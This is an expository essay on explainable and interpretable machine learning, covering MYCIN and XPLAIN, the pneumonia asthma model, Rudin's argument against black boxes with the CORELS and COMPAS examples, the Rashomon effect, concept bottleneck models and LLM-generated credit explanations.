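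The doctor could interrupt with two commands, WHY and HOW. In one sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It lists what it has already established, that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. It then prints the rest of the rule: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae family. A second WHY moves up one level, and MYCIN prints that the purpose of finding the category is to identify the organism.

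The doctor then types HOW, followed by the number of the fact about oxygen, and MYCIN prints the rule that supported it. When the doctor does the same for the stain, MYCIN prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

These explanations are intrinsic and highly faithful, since MYCIN made them by translating the rules it had run into English. But the certainty factors were less transparent than they look. Clancey says in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that the certainty factors in many rules mixed the strength of the evidence with a judgement of costs and benefits. A diagnosis could get a higher number because it was important to consider when choosing treatment. A doctor who saw 0.4 beside *E. coli* could not tell how much of the figure reflected how likely the bacterium was, which bears on whether the output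 is correct, and how much reflected caution about treatment.

### What the tetracycline rule left out

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in 1975 and later built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One of the rules was:

> If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline.

Looking back, Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that he knew what all the words meant but couldn't understand why the rule was correct. MYCIN could not have told him. It could print the rule, and it could print that a patient was six and that the rule therefore applied, but the medical grounds were nowhere in the program. Clancey sets them out as a chain:

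1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds in the child's growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change to the body.
5. So the doctor should not give the drug.

The first three steps are facts about children and drugs, and the fourth is a value judgement. Clancey remarks that nobody feels compelled to ask why people don't want black teeth, but without that value judgement, the fact about teeth would not be a reason to withhold the drug.

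A doctor who knows the chain can also see when the rule should be broken. Suppose a seven-year-old has a fatal infection and tetracycline is the only drug that will work. Saving her life matters more than preventing discoloured teeth. A doctor who knows only the rule has no way to see this, or to tell whether the age limit is right. Clancey's later article gives the limit as seven instead of eight, and nothing in either version of the rule shows which is correct.

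Other rules had similar gaps. Wallis and Shortliffe mention a rule for choosing the antibiotic carbenicillin together with an aminoglycoside, which omits that the two drugs reinforce each other against certain serious infections. Mueller and colleagues cite a rule that an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection, but the program did not include how living there could lead to one.

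Clancey thinks that for definitions, and for simple facts such as MYCIN's rule that male patients are not pregnant, it is enough to say what kind of rule it is. Rules that rest on a disease process need more explanation. It is hard to know how much more, because each step in the process could have its own explanation, down to the chemistry of how tetracycline binds. Clancey's answer is that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something they already understand.

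A false explanation can also satisfy people. Medical students learned that patients with bacterial meningitis have low glucose in their spinal fluid because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey says that biologists have discredited this explanation, though it still helps students remember the association. Low glucose is still a sign of bacterial meningitis, so the rule is correct despite the false explanation.

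The experts may not have had these reasons in mind, since Clancey found that doctors very often could not say why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't using them. He thinks it is efficient to skip the intermediate steps, since they are the same for every patient. So the rules may have matched how experts think in ordinary cases while leaving out what would justify their conclusions.

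### How XPLAIN kept the reasons

William Swartout tried to build a system that kept the reasons behind its actions. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares an expert system to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. Programmers need reasons for what they put in a program, but the program runs just as well if they never record them. Swartout reserves the word "justification" for explanations of why a system's actions are reasonable in terms of the principles of its field.

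He tested his approach on a program that advised doctors on doses of the heart drug digitalis. Digitalis is hard to prescribe because a toxic dose is not much larger than a helpful one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. The original Digitalis Advisor, developed at MIT, generated explanations by translating its code into English. If a doctor asked why it needed the patient's calcium level, it printed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium.

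In informal trials in 1979, medical students and fellows used the program while Swartout tried to answer their questions. One of them asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The program could not have given that answer, because its code did not include the medical knowledge used to write it.

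In XPLAIN, an automatic program writer creates the advisor from two bodies of knowledge that people have supplied, and records why it includes each step.

The **domain model** contains facts about the field, but not instructions for what a doctor should do. For example, either low potassium or too much digitalis makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat.

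The **domain principles** are rules for what to do. One is, roughly, that the dose should be lower when a patient has a finding that adds to a danger the drug also causes. It doesn't mention potassium or digitalis, so it could apply to other drugs too.

The program writer starts from the goal of administering digitalis and breaks it into increasingly specific goals until it reaches simple operations such as multiplication. To anticipate toxicity, it searches the domain model for findings that fit the principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, among others, writes a check for each, and saves each match in the tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure.

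When the new advisor asks for the potassium level and a doctor types "why?", XPLAIN uses that structure to generate an answer. It prints that low potassium can lead to ventricular fibrillation by the route just described, that digitalis acts on the heart in the same way, and that the program therefore reduces the dose if potassium is low. Unlike MYCIN's answers, this one contains a normative reason for a decision.

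The advisor's behaviour also depends on that reason, as basing requires. If someone deleted the link between potassium and the heart's pacemaker from the domain model and ran the program writer again, the new advisor would not check potassium for this purpose. By contrast, MYCIN's tetracycline rule would have stayed the same until somebody rewrote it by hand, whatever anyone discovered about teeth.

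Writing down the grounds exposed a mistake in the original advisor. It treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to digitalis, and included a factor of 0.67 for it when reducing the dose. But myxedema didn't fit the pattern in the domain principle. Swartout and his colleagues checked the medical literature and learned that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates. The program needed to account for myxedema when estimating how fast the drug leaves the body, rather than as a sensitivity. The old advisor could print every step of how it handled myxedema, but those steps didn't reveal the mistake.

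XPLAIN's justifications did not cover everything. In one of Swartout's examples, a patient has high calcium, and the advisor multiplies a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to get 0.20. The domain model explains why the dose should be lower, but not why it should be a fifth lower. XPLAIN prompted the developer for such numbers when it needed them. In Swartout's printed examples, the old advisor multiplies by 0.75 when calcium is above 10, and the new one by 0.8 when it is above 11. The causal facts give no reason to prefer either. For some rules, nobody could write down the grounds. Mueller and colleagues also point out that the causes behind a useful medical association may be poorly understood or involve too much scientific detail to include.

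### Which explanations people accept

Researchers came to distinguish three types of explanation that an expert system can give. A MYCIN rule illustrates all three: if the patient has bacterial meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available and the patient is taking steroids, then *E. coli* is one of the possible causes.

| Type | What it tells the user | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
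| **Trace** | Which steps led to the conclusion | The patient has bacterial meningitis and takes steroids, so the rule applied |
| **Strategy** | What plan the program is following | It is looking for factors that make unusual causes worth considering |
| **Justification** | Why a step is sound | Steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

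MYCIN could only give traces. Clancey argues that it could not explain its strategy either, because nobody had recorded the plan behind the order of a rule's conditions. Sometimes there was no plan, because MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order. It often considered one hypothesis before another only because somebody had typed in that rule first.

Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, compared the three types of explanation in a laboratory experiment. Twenty practising auditors evaluated the outputs of a simulated auditing expert system, and the researchers examined how the explanations changed the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed attitudes most.

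This fits Swartout's observation that users ask for justifications, but the evidence is modest because the study used only twenty auditors and a simulated system. The study also measured acceptance. If a justification makes people more willing to accept a conclusion whether or not it is correct, it will help them when the system is right and harm them when it is wrong. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply to other fields where decisions are important and people cannot easily check them. In those fields, people would also find it hardest to notice that a persuasive justification had misled them.

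Mueller and colleagues warn that justifications can be deceptive, because they may aim to convince the user instead of setting out the knowledge behind a decision. Their example is a system that claims to draw on the best physicians in the country. This claim might get more doctors to use the system, but they would learn nothing from it about where the system is strong or likely to fail. If true, the claim is some reason to trust the system in general, but a much weaker reason to believe its conclusion about a particular patient. It also gives a doctor who disagrees no medical reasoning to examine, such as the link between steroids and the immune system, which she could look up.

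Swartout thought some inaccuracy could be useful. Teachers often give a simplified account first and correct it later, and he suggested that XPLAIN might do the same with what he called "white lies". It could first describe an older version of the program, which reduced the dose by a fixed percentage, and then explain that the current version uses a sliding scale. This seems harmless if the correction always follows, but a doctor who stops reading before reaching it will be wrong about how the program chose the dose.

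### Whose reasons they are

XPLAIN shows that a readable program can give normative reasons for its advice if people write them in, but this does not make the reasons good. XPLAIN could not test whether low potassium really affects the heart in the way its domain model said. If the model had contained a false claim, the program writer would have used it, and doctors would have received a false justification stated as confidently as a true one.

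In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues regarded the justification of a rule as objective documentation of why it was correct. He came to think this was a misunderstanding, and by 1993 he preferred to call the justification a "design rationale", which helps people interpret why someone wrote the rule and improve it, but does not prove it correct. He compared the builders of expert systems to priests who receive the word from experts and pass it down to ordinary people as commandments. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later decided that "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know" would have been more accurate.

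So the reasons rest on the authority of the people who supplied them. This need not be troubling, since most doctors take the chemistry of tetracycline on authority too. But it is important that readers can question the authority. When a reason is written down, they can compare it with the medical literature, as Swartout's team did with myxedema, and named people can defend or withdraw it.

None of this carries over directly to a model that learns its rules from data, even when the rules are as easy to read as MYCIN's. XPLAIN could record the reasons for its code because the program writer derived the code from them. Training keeps rules that fit past examples, without requiring a reason why they should hold. There is therefore no rationale to record unless developers build reasons in, as some have recently tried to do.

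Someone could examine a learned rule afterwards and try to supply medical grounds for it. Swartout considered a similar idea, a program that would analyse finished code and work out the principles behind it. He thought it would need as much knowledge as XPLAIN and that its results could be ambiguous, because more than one set of principles might fit the same code. When a person wrote the code, at least one of those sets is what they had in mind, but a learned rule may have no such principles behind it. It may reflect a peculiarity of the records it came from, and a doctor may still be able to think of a plausible mechanism for it.

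Similarly, some of MYCIN's rules were what Clancey calls "empirical associations", where doctors know that two things go together but don't understand why. How often such a rule has held can still be good evidence for it. But that evidence supports using the rule on a new patient only if she resembles the earlier patients in whatever made it hold, which is hard to identify without knowing why the two things go together.

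## A readable pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

People wrote the rules in MYCIN and XPLAIN. A model that learns from records instead can contain things nobody would have written, even when every part of it is readable. The best-known example is a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they had asthma.

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recall in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks predicted best but that the project judged them too dangerous to try on patients. A less accurate program that learned readable rules from the same kind of records had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned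 it too.

The researchers knew how to remove asthma from a neural network, for instance by retraining it without that feature, but they were more worried about patterns they couldn't see. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive treatment, for example, the network might recommend sending them home. So the project used logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight.

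### Reading a risk score off a set of curves

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the pneumonia records with a generalised additive model, or GAM, which is nearly as easy to read as logistic regression but more flexible. It has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each x is a feature, such as age or temperature, and each f is a curve that the model learns from the data. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line, but in a GAM the curves can bend, so age can make no difference before 50 and a large difference after 70.

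Some features matter in combination, so Caruana and colleagues used an extended version, GA²M, that adds terms for selected pairs. The program first fits the single curves, then ranks every possible pair by how much it explains of what the curves don't, and keeps the best few (10 of 1,035 for pneumonia). A person can view each pair as a coloured map. The map for age and cancer shows that cancer adds the most risk in the youngest adults.

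A reader can work out a patient's risk by adding the baseline β₀ to the height of each curve at the patient's value. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts the total score s into a probability of death. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%, and each point added to the score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. An 86-year-old gets about +0.35 for age, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If all her other terms are zero, her total is −0.85 and her risk is 30%.

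The model computes its output by adding these contributions, so no separate procedure has to estimate them. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a contribution of +0.35 always means a higher risk than average, whereas the refused man's attributions changed with the applicant he was compared to.

The dataset describes 14,199 patients by 46 features, and 10.86% of the patients died. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

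| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many decision trees combined) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees added one after another) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA²M | 0.858 |

The table omits the neural networks from the 1990s. They beat logistic regression on these records by about 0.02, so the readable model was at least close to them.

Caruana and colleagues also tested the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. GA²M scored 0.783 and LogitBoost 0.784. But the GA²M had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read, so the researchers looked at the largest terms for each patient. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the top four all counted previous hospital stays. Those stays are good evidence that he will return, but they don't show what is wrong with him.

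### Why the asthmatics survived

The new pneumonia model learned the asthma pattern again. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

Suppose the model gives an asthmatic woman a low risk score, and its explanation shows that asthma lowered the score. This explanation is exactly faithful. Her asthma is even some evidence that the score is correct, if the score means that she will probably survive with the care asthmatics usually get. But it is no reason to send her home, because she would then lose the treatment that made asthmatics' scores low. The facts about intensive care are an undercutting defeater, since they remove the support that a low score would otherwise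 give to the conclusion that she would be safe at home.

So whether the model is good depends on the decision it is used for. Caruana (2022) says the model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments. The insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, while doctors are deciding whether to provide that care.

Doctors can easily repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Deciding how much it should raise the risk is harder, because the records contain little evidence of what happens to asthmatics who go without intensive care. The number has to come from medical judgement, much as XPLAIN's developers had to supply its dose factors. The repaired model may also do slightly worse on test patients, because their records contain the same pattern, so a hospital that chose purely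 by test accuracy could choose the more dangerous, unrepaired model.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old neural networks had probably learned the chest pain pattern too. Nobody realised because the rule-learning program had produced no rule about it, so the researchers in the 1990s were apparently right to worry about patterns they couldn't see.

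Other curves are harder to interpret, such as the one for age, where risk jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump. The second might be an accident of the data, or doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, and the curve would look the same either way. If doctors do treat these patients differently, part of a patient's high score reflects that treatment, which would be a reason to treat the patient better. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal, since they would change if the model were retrained with a correlated feature added or removed.

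The asthma term stood out because it contradicted what doctors knew. Reviewers would be much more likely to miss a term that was wrong but medically plausible.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that institutions should make high-stakes decisions with models like this one instead of explaining opaque models afterwards, partly because post-hoc explanations are unreliable. If a simple stand-in agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it gets the black box's output wrong for about one person in ten, and nobody knows which people those are.

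Rudin adds that a stand-in model can match the original model's outputs and still be wrong about the reasons for them. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. She argues that criminal history and age are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in could reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never used it.

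Rudin also argues that black boxes are usually unnecessary. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% as long as the data stayed the same. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed faults in the data that the team could correct. She says she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. This is one researcher's experience, mainly with tables, but it includes healthcare, criminal justice and finance.

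Readable models also make it easier to catch mistakes and to take account of information they leave out. COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. It also requires more than 130 answers about each defendant. If clerks have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each answer, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

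Rudin considers a law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box. Rudin also offers a weaker rule that would only require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform. She admits that good interpretable models take more computing and expertise to build, that companies profit from secrecy, and that too broad a ban could drive firms out of useful work.

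Her main exhibit against COMPAS comes from CORELS, a program that learns short lists of rules. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, designed it to minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to lower the error rate by at least half a percentage point. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS calculates a limit on how good any completion of an unfinished list could be, and drops the list if it has already found one that beats this limit. When it stops, it has proved that no other list built from the same candidate rules scores better on the training data.

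On records from Broward County, Florida, it produced this list:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The lists CORELS learned correctly predicted about 66.5% of test cases on average, and COMPAS about 66.0%. This difference is much smaller than the variation between test samples, so their accuracy is best treated as equal.

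### Age and sex as grounds for detention

Anyone reading the list can see that the first rule predicts a future arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a woman of the same age and record or a 30-year-old man with three prior offences.

Angelino and colleagues say that in a rule list "the rules provide a reason for each prediction". This is partly right, because young men in these records were often arrested again. But the evidence may be weak. CORELS gives each rule whichever prediction makes fewer mistakes, so a rule can predict arrest when only slightly more than half of the people it covers were arrested. This treats detaining a harmless man and releasing one who will be arrested as equally bad. Someone who thinks detaining the harmless man is worse needs stronger evidence before detaining anybody. Angelino and colleagues say that people cannot use these models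 for policy-making, partly because the models ignore how much harm each kind of mistake does. An arrest also differs from a crime, since it depends on what the police do as well as on what the man does.

A defender of the first rule could say that pretrial detention is meant to prevent harm, not to punish. If judges may detain people for being dangerous, they should use whatever predicts danger, and ignoring age would mean detaining some safer people in place of more dangerous ones.

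The obvious objection is that the rule isn't based on anything the man has done. He can't change his age or sex, and he would lose his freedom because of how other young men behaved. Prior offences are easier to defend as grounds because he could have avoided committing them.

The objection seems stronger for sex than for age. Everyone who reaches 21 has been through the age range in the first rule, though that is little comfort to someone detained at 19. More importantly, the prediction doesn't need sex. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it found this list, with accuracy again comparable to that of COMPAS:

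1. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is under 25 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A court that used the first list would therefore detain some people because they are men, without making noticeably better predictions. In the second list, age matters only for people who already have a record.

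Both lists leave the dispute about race unresolved. COMPAS and CORELS each wrongly predicted arrest more often for black defendants than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues point out that, on average, black defendants in the data were younger and had longer records, with 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white defendants. They claim only that people can argue about fairness more easily when they can see the rules, not that their lists are fair.

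### Equally accurate models that give different reasons

The two lists give different predictions for some people. The first predicts that the 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, and the second predicts that he won't. The predictions are reversed for a 24-year-old with two prior offences. Each list shows the actual reason for its prediction, and accuracy gives no grounds for preferring one list to the other.

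The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the Rashomon set of a reference model f₀ as

R(ε) = { f in F : err(f) ≤ err(f₀) + ε }

where F is the class of models under consideration and err is the share of test cases a model gets wrong. If ε is 0.01, the set contains every model in the class that makes at most one more mistake per hundred cases than f₀.

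These sets can be large. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) displayed the 1,365 best small decision trees for the COMPAS data in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*. They also compared different types of model on credit records from FICO, the American credit-scoring company. To measure how much a model relied on a feature, they scrambled that feature's values and recorded how far the model's error rose. A figure of 1.18 means the error rose by 18%, and 1.00 means it did not rise.

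| Model | Accuracy | External risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving credit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

A bank using logistic regression could honestly tell many refused applicants that they were using too much of their available credit. If it had used the additive model, that would rarely have been the reason for refusal.

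Rudin uses the effect to support her case, arguing that when many different models are accurate, some of them are probably simple. If every complicated model has a simple one close to it, a wider spread of accurate models must include more simple ones. Rudin and colleagues say that noisy outcomes, such as whether someone will default or be arrested, tend to produce large sets of accurate models. On the FICO data, they found a decision tree with seven end points that was correct about 72% of the time, the same as an eight-layer neural network.

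But the effect also limits what a readable model can justify. Reading the model can show why it gave an output without showing that the evidence favours that output over the opposite one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) takes the phrase "crisis of justifiability" from Black, Raghavan and Solon for cases where one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate one would approve. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that decisions are hard to justify on substantive grounds when they depend on which of several defensible models an institution uses.

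Breiman suggested combining many good models into one, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out that the problem may remain, since there may also be many good combinations. The problem also affects advice to applicants. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) reports that a counterfactual from one of the good models often fails on others, so a man who pays off the debt mentioned in his letter may still be refused if the bank has retrained its model.

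Opaque models have the same problem, and Caraker and colleagues' result about retraining is one form of it. With a readable model, people can at least see what they would be choosing between.

### Choosing a model whose grounds one can defend

Rudin regards the existence of many good models as an advantage. When several models fit the data about equally well, people who know the field can choose among them for other reasons without losing accuracy. Rudin and colleagues describe interactive tools for browsing the whole set. A lender could require that missing more payments never lowers an applicant's predicted risk, or choose the model that does best on some measure of fairness. *Position* (2024) suggests robustness and agreement with expert knowledge as further criteria. Choosing at random is not neutral, because the model drawn may discriminate far more than the least discriminatory one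 in the set, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026).

This is a good reply because, although nobody wrote the learned rules, somebody chose them and can be asked why. A court that adopts the second CORELS list can say that the list predicts as well as the first and doesn't use being male as a reason to detain someone.

However, a good reason for choosing a model is not always a good reason for each of its outputs. The 24-year-old with two prior offences can object that the first list would have cleared him. Saying that the court wanted to avoid using sex as a factor does little to answer him. The court has to defend the rule that flagged him by showing that people under 25 with two or three offences are arrested often enough to warrant detention. If it can't, the disagreement between equally good models is a reason to look at his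 case more closely.

An institution such as a lender could also abuse its freedom to choose by searching the set for a model that refuses, on respectable-looking grounds, the people the lender already wants to refuse. Unlike a rigged LIME or SHAP explanation, the model's explanation would contain nothing false, so an auditor would need to know which other models the lender had considered and why it rejected them.

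### Neural networks with readable parts

Nearly all of these successes involve data in tables. Keeping a model to what *Position* (2026) calls "humanscale complexity" is harder when its input is a photograph, which has millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Text poses a similar problem, because a formula that gives points to single words is easy to read but will treat "not good" much like "good".

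Researchers have tried to build readable steps into neural networks without making the whole model simple. Rudin describes a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs and using a weighted sum of the similarities to choose the label. It labels one bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known clay-coloured sparrows. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were made from. The comparison is a real step in the computation, but the network also learns what counts as similar. A person who sees two matching heads may assume that the stripes matter when the network has matched their brightness.

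Concept bottleneck models use words instead of pictures. One part of the network predicts concepts that people have named, such as "streaked breast" or "short beak", and a second part predicts the bird's species from those concepts alone. This comes closer to justifying the output, because a birdwatcher can check in a field guide whether a streaked breast is a reason to call a bird a sparrow. She can also correct a concept the network got wrong and see whether the label changes.

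The concepts may not mean what their names suggest. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls concept leakage, in which concept values carry extra information, the most fundamental drawback of these models. Suppose the network gives "streaked breast" a value of 0.83 for one species and 0.87 for another, though both are equally streaked. The second part of the model can use the difference to tell them apart. If it does, the stated reason is not the real one. Other drawbacks listed in the survey include fragility to small changes in the input and unpredictable results when people correct a concept.

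*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses such corrections to test faithfulness. If a model relies on its concepts, correcting their values should improve its predictions. Early in training, the paper's model gave different values for the concept "athletic performance" depending on the class it was about to predict. A penalty for leakage reduced this. Researchers still disagree about how serious leakage is, with recent titles ranging from *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) to *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

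A third approach makes clear which parts of the input a network used. In their 2025 journal article *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations*, Swamy and colleagues reject both explaining black boxes and a return to traditional simple models. They want explanations that are immediate, accurate, consistent, understandable and useful for deciding what to do, and they propose a design called InterpretCC. People sort the features into meaningful groups. For each case, one part of the network selects a few groups and sends each to a small expert network that receives no other input. Harder cases can use more groups.

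Swamy and colleagues say this makes the explanation accurate with 100% certainty. That seems right about which groups of features the experts received, but the experts are still neural networks, and the explanation does not show what they did with those features. A teacher might learn that the model predicted a student would fail because of his homework record, but not whether late work or wrong answers counted against the student. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are only as actionable as the features people put in. In their breast cancer example, the features describe cell nuclei, which a patient cannot change.

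They also expect developers to keep preferring large pretrained networks because these are capable and easy to use. Nobody has a readable replacement for large language models with similar ability, so researchers mostly study the internals of finished models.

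## Credit decisions told as stories for the people affected

Few people refused a loan could do much with a letter that read "debt 0.30, income 0.20", even if both numbers were right. Human-centred explanations are meant to give them something they can use. Much of the case for such explanations comes from Miller, who surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other.

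### What people ask for when they ask why

People who want a contrast expected something else to happen, which Miller calls the foil. If someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door, "Because she was hot" is a good answer if they expected her to leave it closed, but a bad one if they wonder why she didn't turn on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

The refused man could have several foils in mind. He might want to know why the bank refused him instead of approving him, why it refused him but approved his colleague, or why it refused him after lending to him last year. The attributions of 0.30 and 0.20 explain only why his risk is higher than that of A, the approved applicant the bank compared him with. "Your debt is high" does not explain why the bank refused him outright instead of offering a smaller loan.

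Biases affect which one or two causes people select, and Miller reports that people find an explanation more believable when it cites fewer causes. Citing few causes suits understanding better than justification. If the man once repaid a larger loan in full, that is a reason against refusing him. A letter that gives only the two main causes of his score will omit this repayment, but the bank can't show that the refusal was right without weighing it.

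Explanation is also social. People adapt what they say to what they think the listener already believes, and the listener can ask for more. Miller invents a conversation with a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders. A user asks why it labelled one picture a spider instead of a beetle, and the program replies that the animal has eight legs. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it replies that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider".

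With that last question, the user asks for a justification of the program's rule. The refused man could likewise ask how the bank knows that people with debts like his fail to repay.

An honest reply would be statistical, but Miller finds that statistical generalisations don't satisfy people unless they also hear what causes the pattern. So although repayment records are the bank's best evidence, they are likely to be a poor explanation unless someone also explains why debt leads to default.

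### Where the "because" comes from

XAIstories, a method that David Martens and colleagues published in 2025, uses a large language model to write narratives explaining another model's predictions. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* contrasts these narratives with descriptions that only list features. The prompt contains a description of the dataset, the applicant's details, the attribution for each detail and the prediction. Martens and colleagues reported that over 90% of the general audience they surveyed found the stories written from SHAP attributions convincing.

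For the refused man, such a system might write:

> We compared your application with a successful one. Your existing debt counted most against you, followed by your income. High debt leaves little money for new repayments, especially on a modest income.

This is much easier to follow than two numbers, and it has a contrast and only a couple of causes, as Miller would recommend. But only some of it comes from the bank's model:

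| Claim in the letter | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| His debt counted most, then his income | The attributions | True when the bank compares him with A |
| Debt weighs more heavily on a modest income | The language model's guess about the bank's model | True here, but the attributions don't show it |
| High debt leaves little margin for repayments | The language model's general knowledge | True of many borrowers, but not something the bank's model checked |

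The second claim happens to be right. In the bank's model, the man's debt adds 0.20 to the risk at A's income and 0.40 at his own. But the language model received only the totals, 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for income. A different risk model could add those same amounts whatever the man's other circumstances. The attributions would then be the same, and quite possibly the letter too, but the claim would be false.

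The third claim is about borrowers, not about the bank's model. The language model presumably learned it from the many texts in which people give it as a reason to be cautious about debt. It may be a good normative reason for refusing someone, but the bank's model didn't use it to score the man. Suppose two applicants have the same income and each owe $20,000. One repays $800 a month, while the other borrowed from his brother and repays $100. The bank's model uses only income and total debt, so it gives both 0.70, and both could receive this letter even though the second has plenty of margin.

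The letter would at least give him something to dispute, which "debt 0.30" would not. He could send the bank his brother's terms. But if nobody at the bank had adopted the reason in the letter, proving it false would refute only the language model's explanation. His score would still be 0.70, and the bank's grounds for refusing him would be unaffected.

Better prompting may not solve this. The narrativity paper proposes four rules for such prompts, and one requires the narrative to identify the cause-and-effect mechanisms behind the prediction. Attributions contain no mechanisms, so a language model given only attributions has to supply its own to follow the rule.

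### Seven accounts of one loan

The same paper prints seven texts that different methods produced for one applicant. She is 22, rents her home and wants to borrow €3,632 over 24 months. The model classified her as a good credit risk (though a caption refers to a high-risk prediction). The attributions were +0.13 for the loan amount, −0.12 for her age, −0.04 for renting, and −0.03 each for the loan's length and her sex. In the paper's worked example, which has nearly the same figures, positive numbers push towards bad credit risk and negative ones towards good.

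On that reading, her youth helped her, contrary to what most people would expect. One text stated that her youth lowered her risk, and another that it raised her risk. XAIstories treated it as a possible concern that other factors outweighed. The language model may have relied on what lenders usually think about young borrowers instead of the minus sign.

XAIstories also presented the size of the loan as a point in her favour, suggesting that it "may signal confidence in repayment ability", although it was the only one of the five features that counted against her. Worse, the text presented her sex as unimportant and concluded that the model "focused more on financial and situational details than on personal demographics". But age, a demographic feature, had the second-largest attribution, and her sex had as large an attribution as the length of the loan. A reader worried about discrimination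 would have been better off with the raw list.

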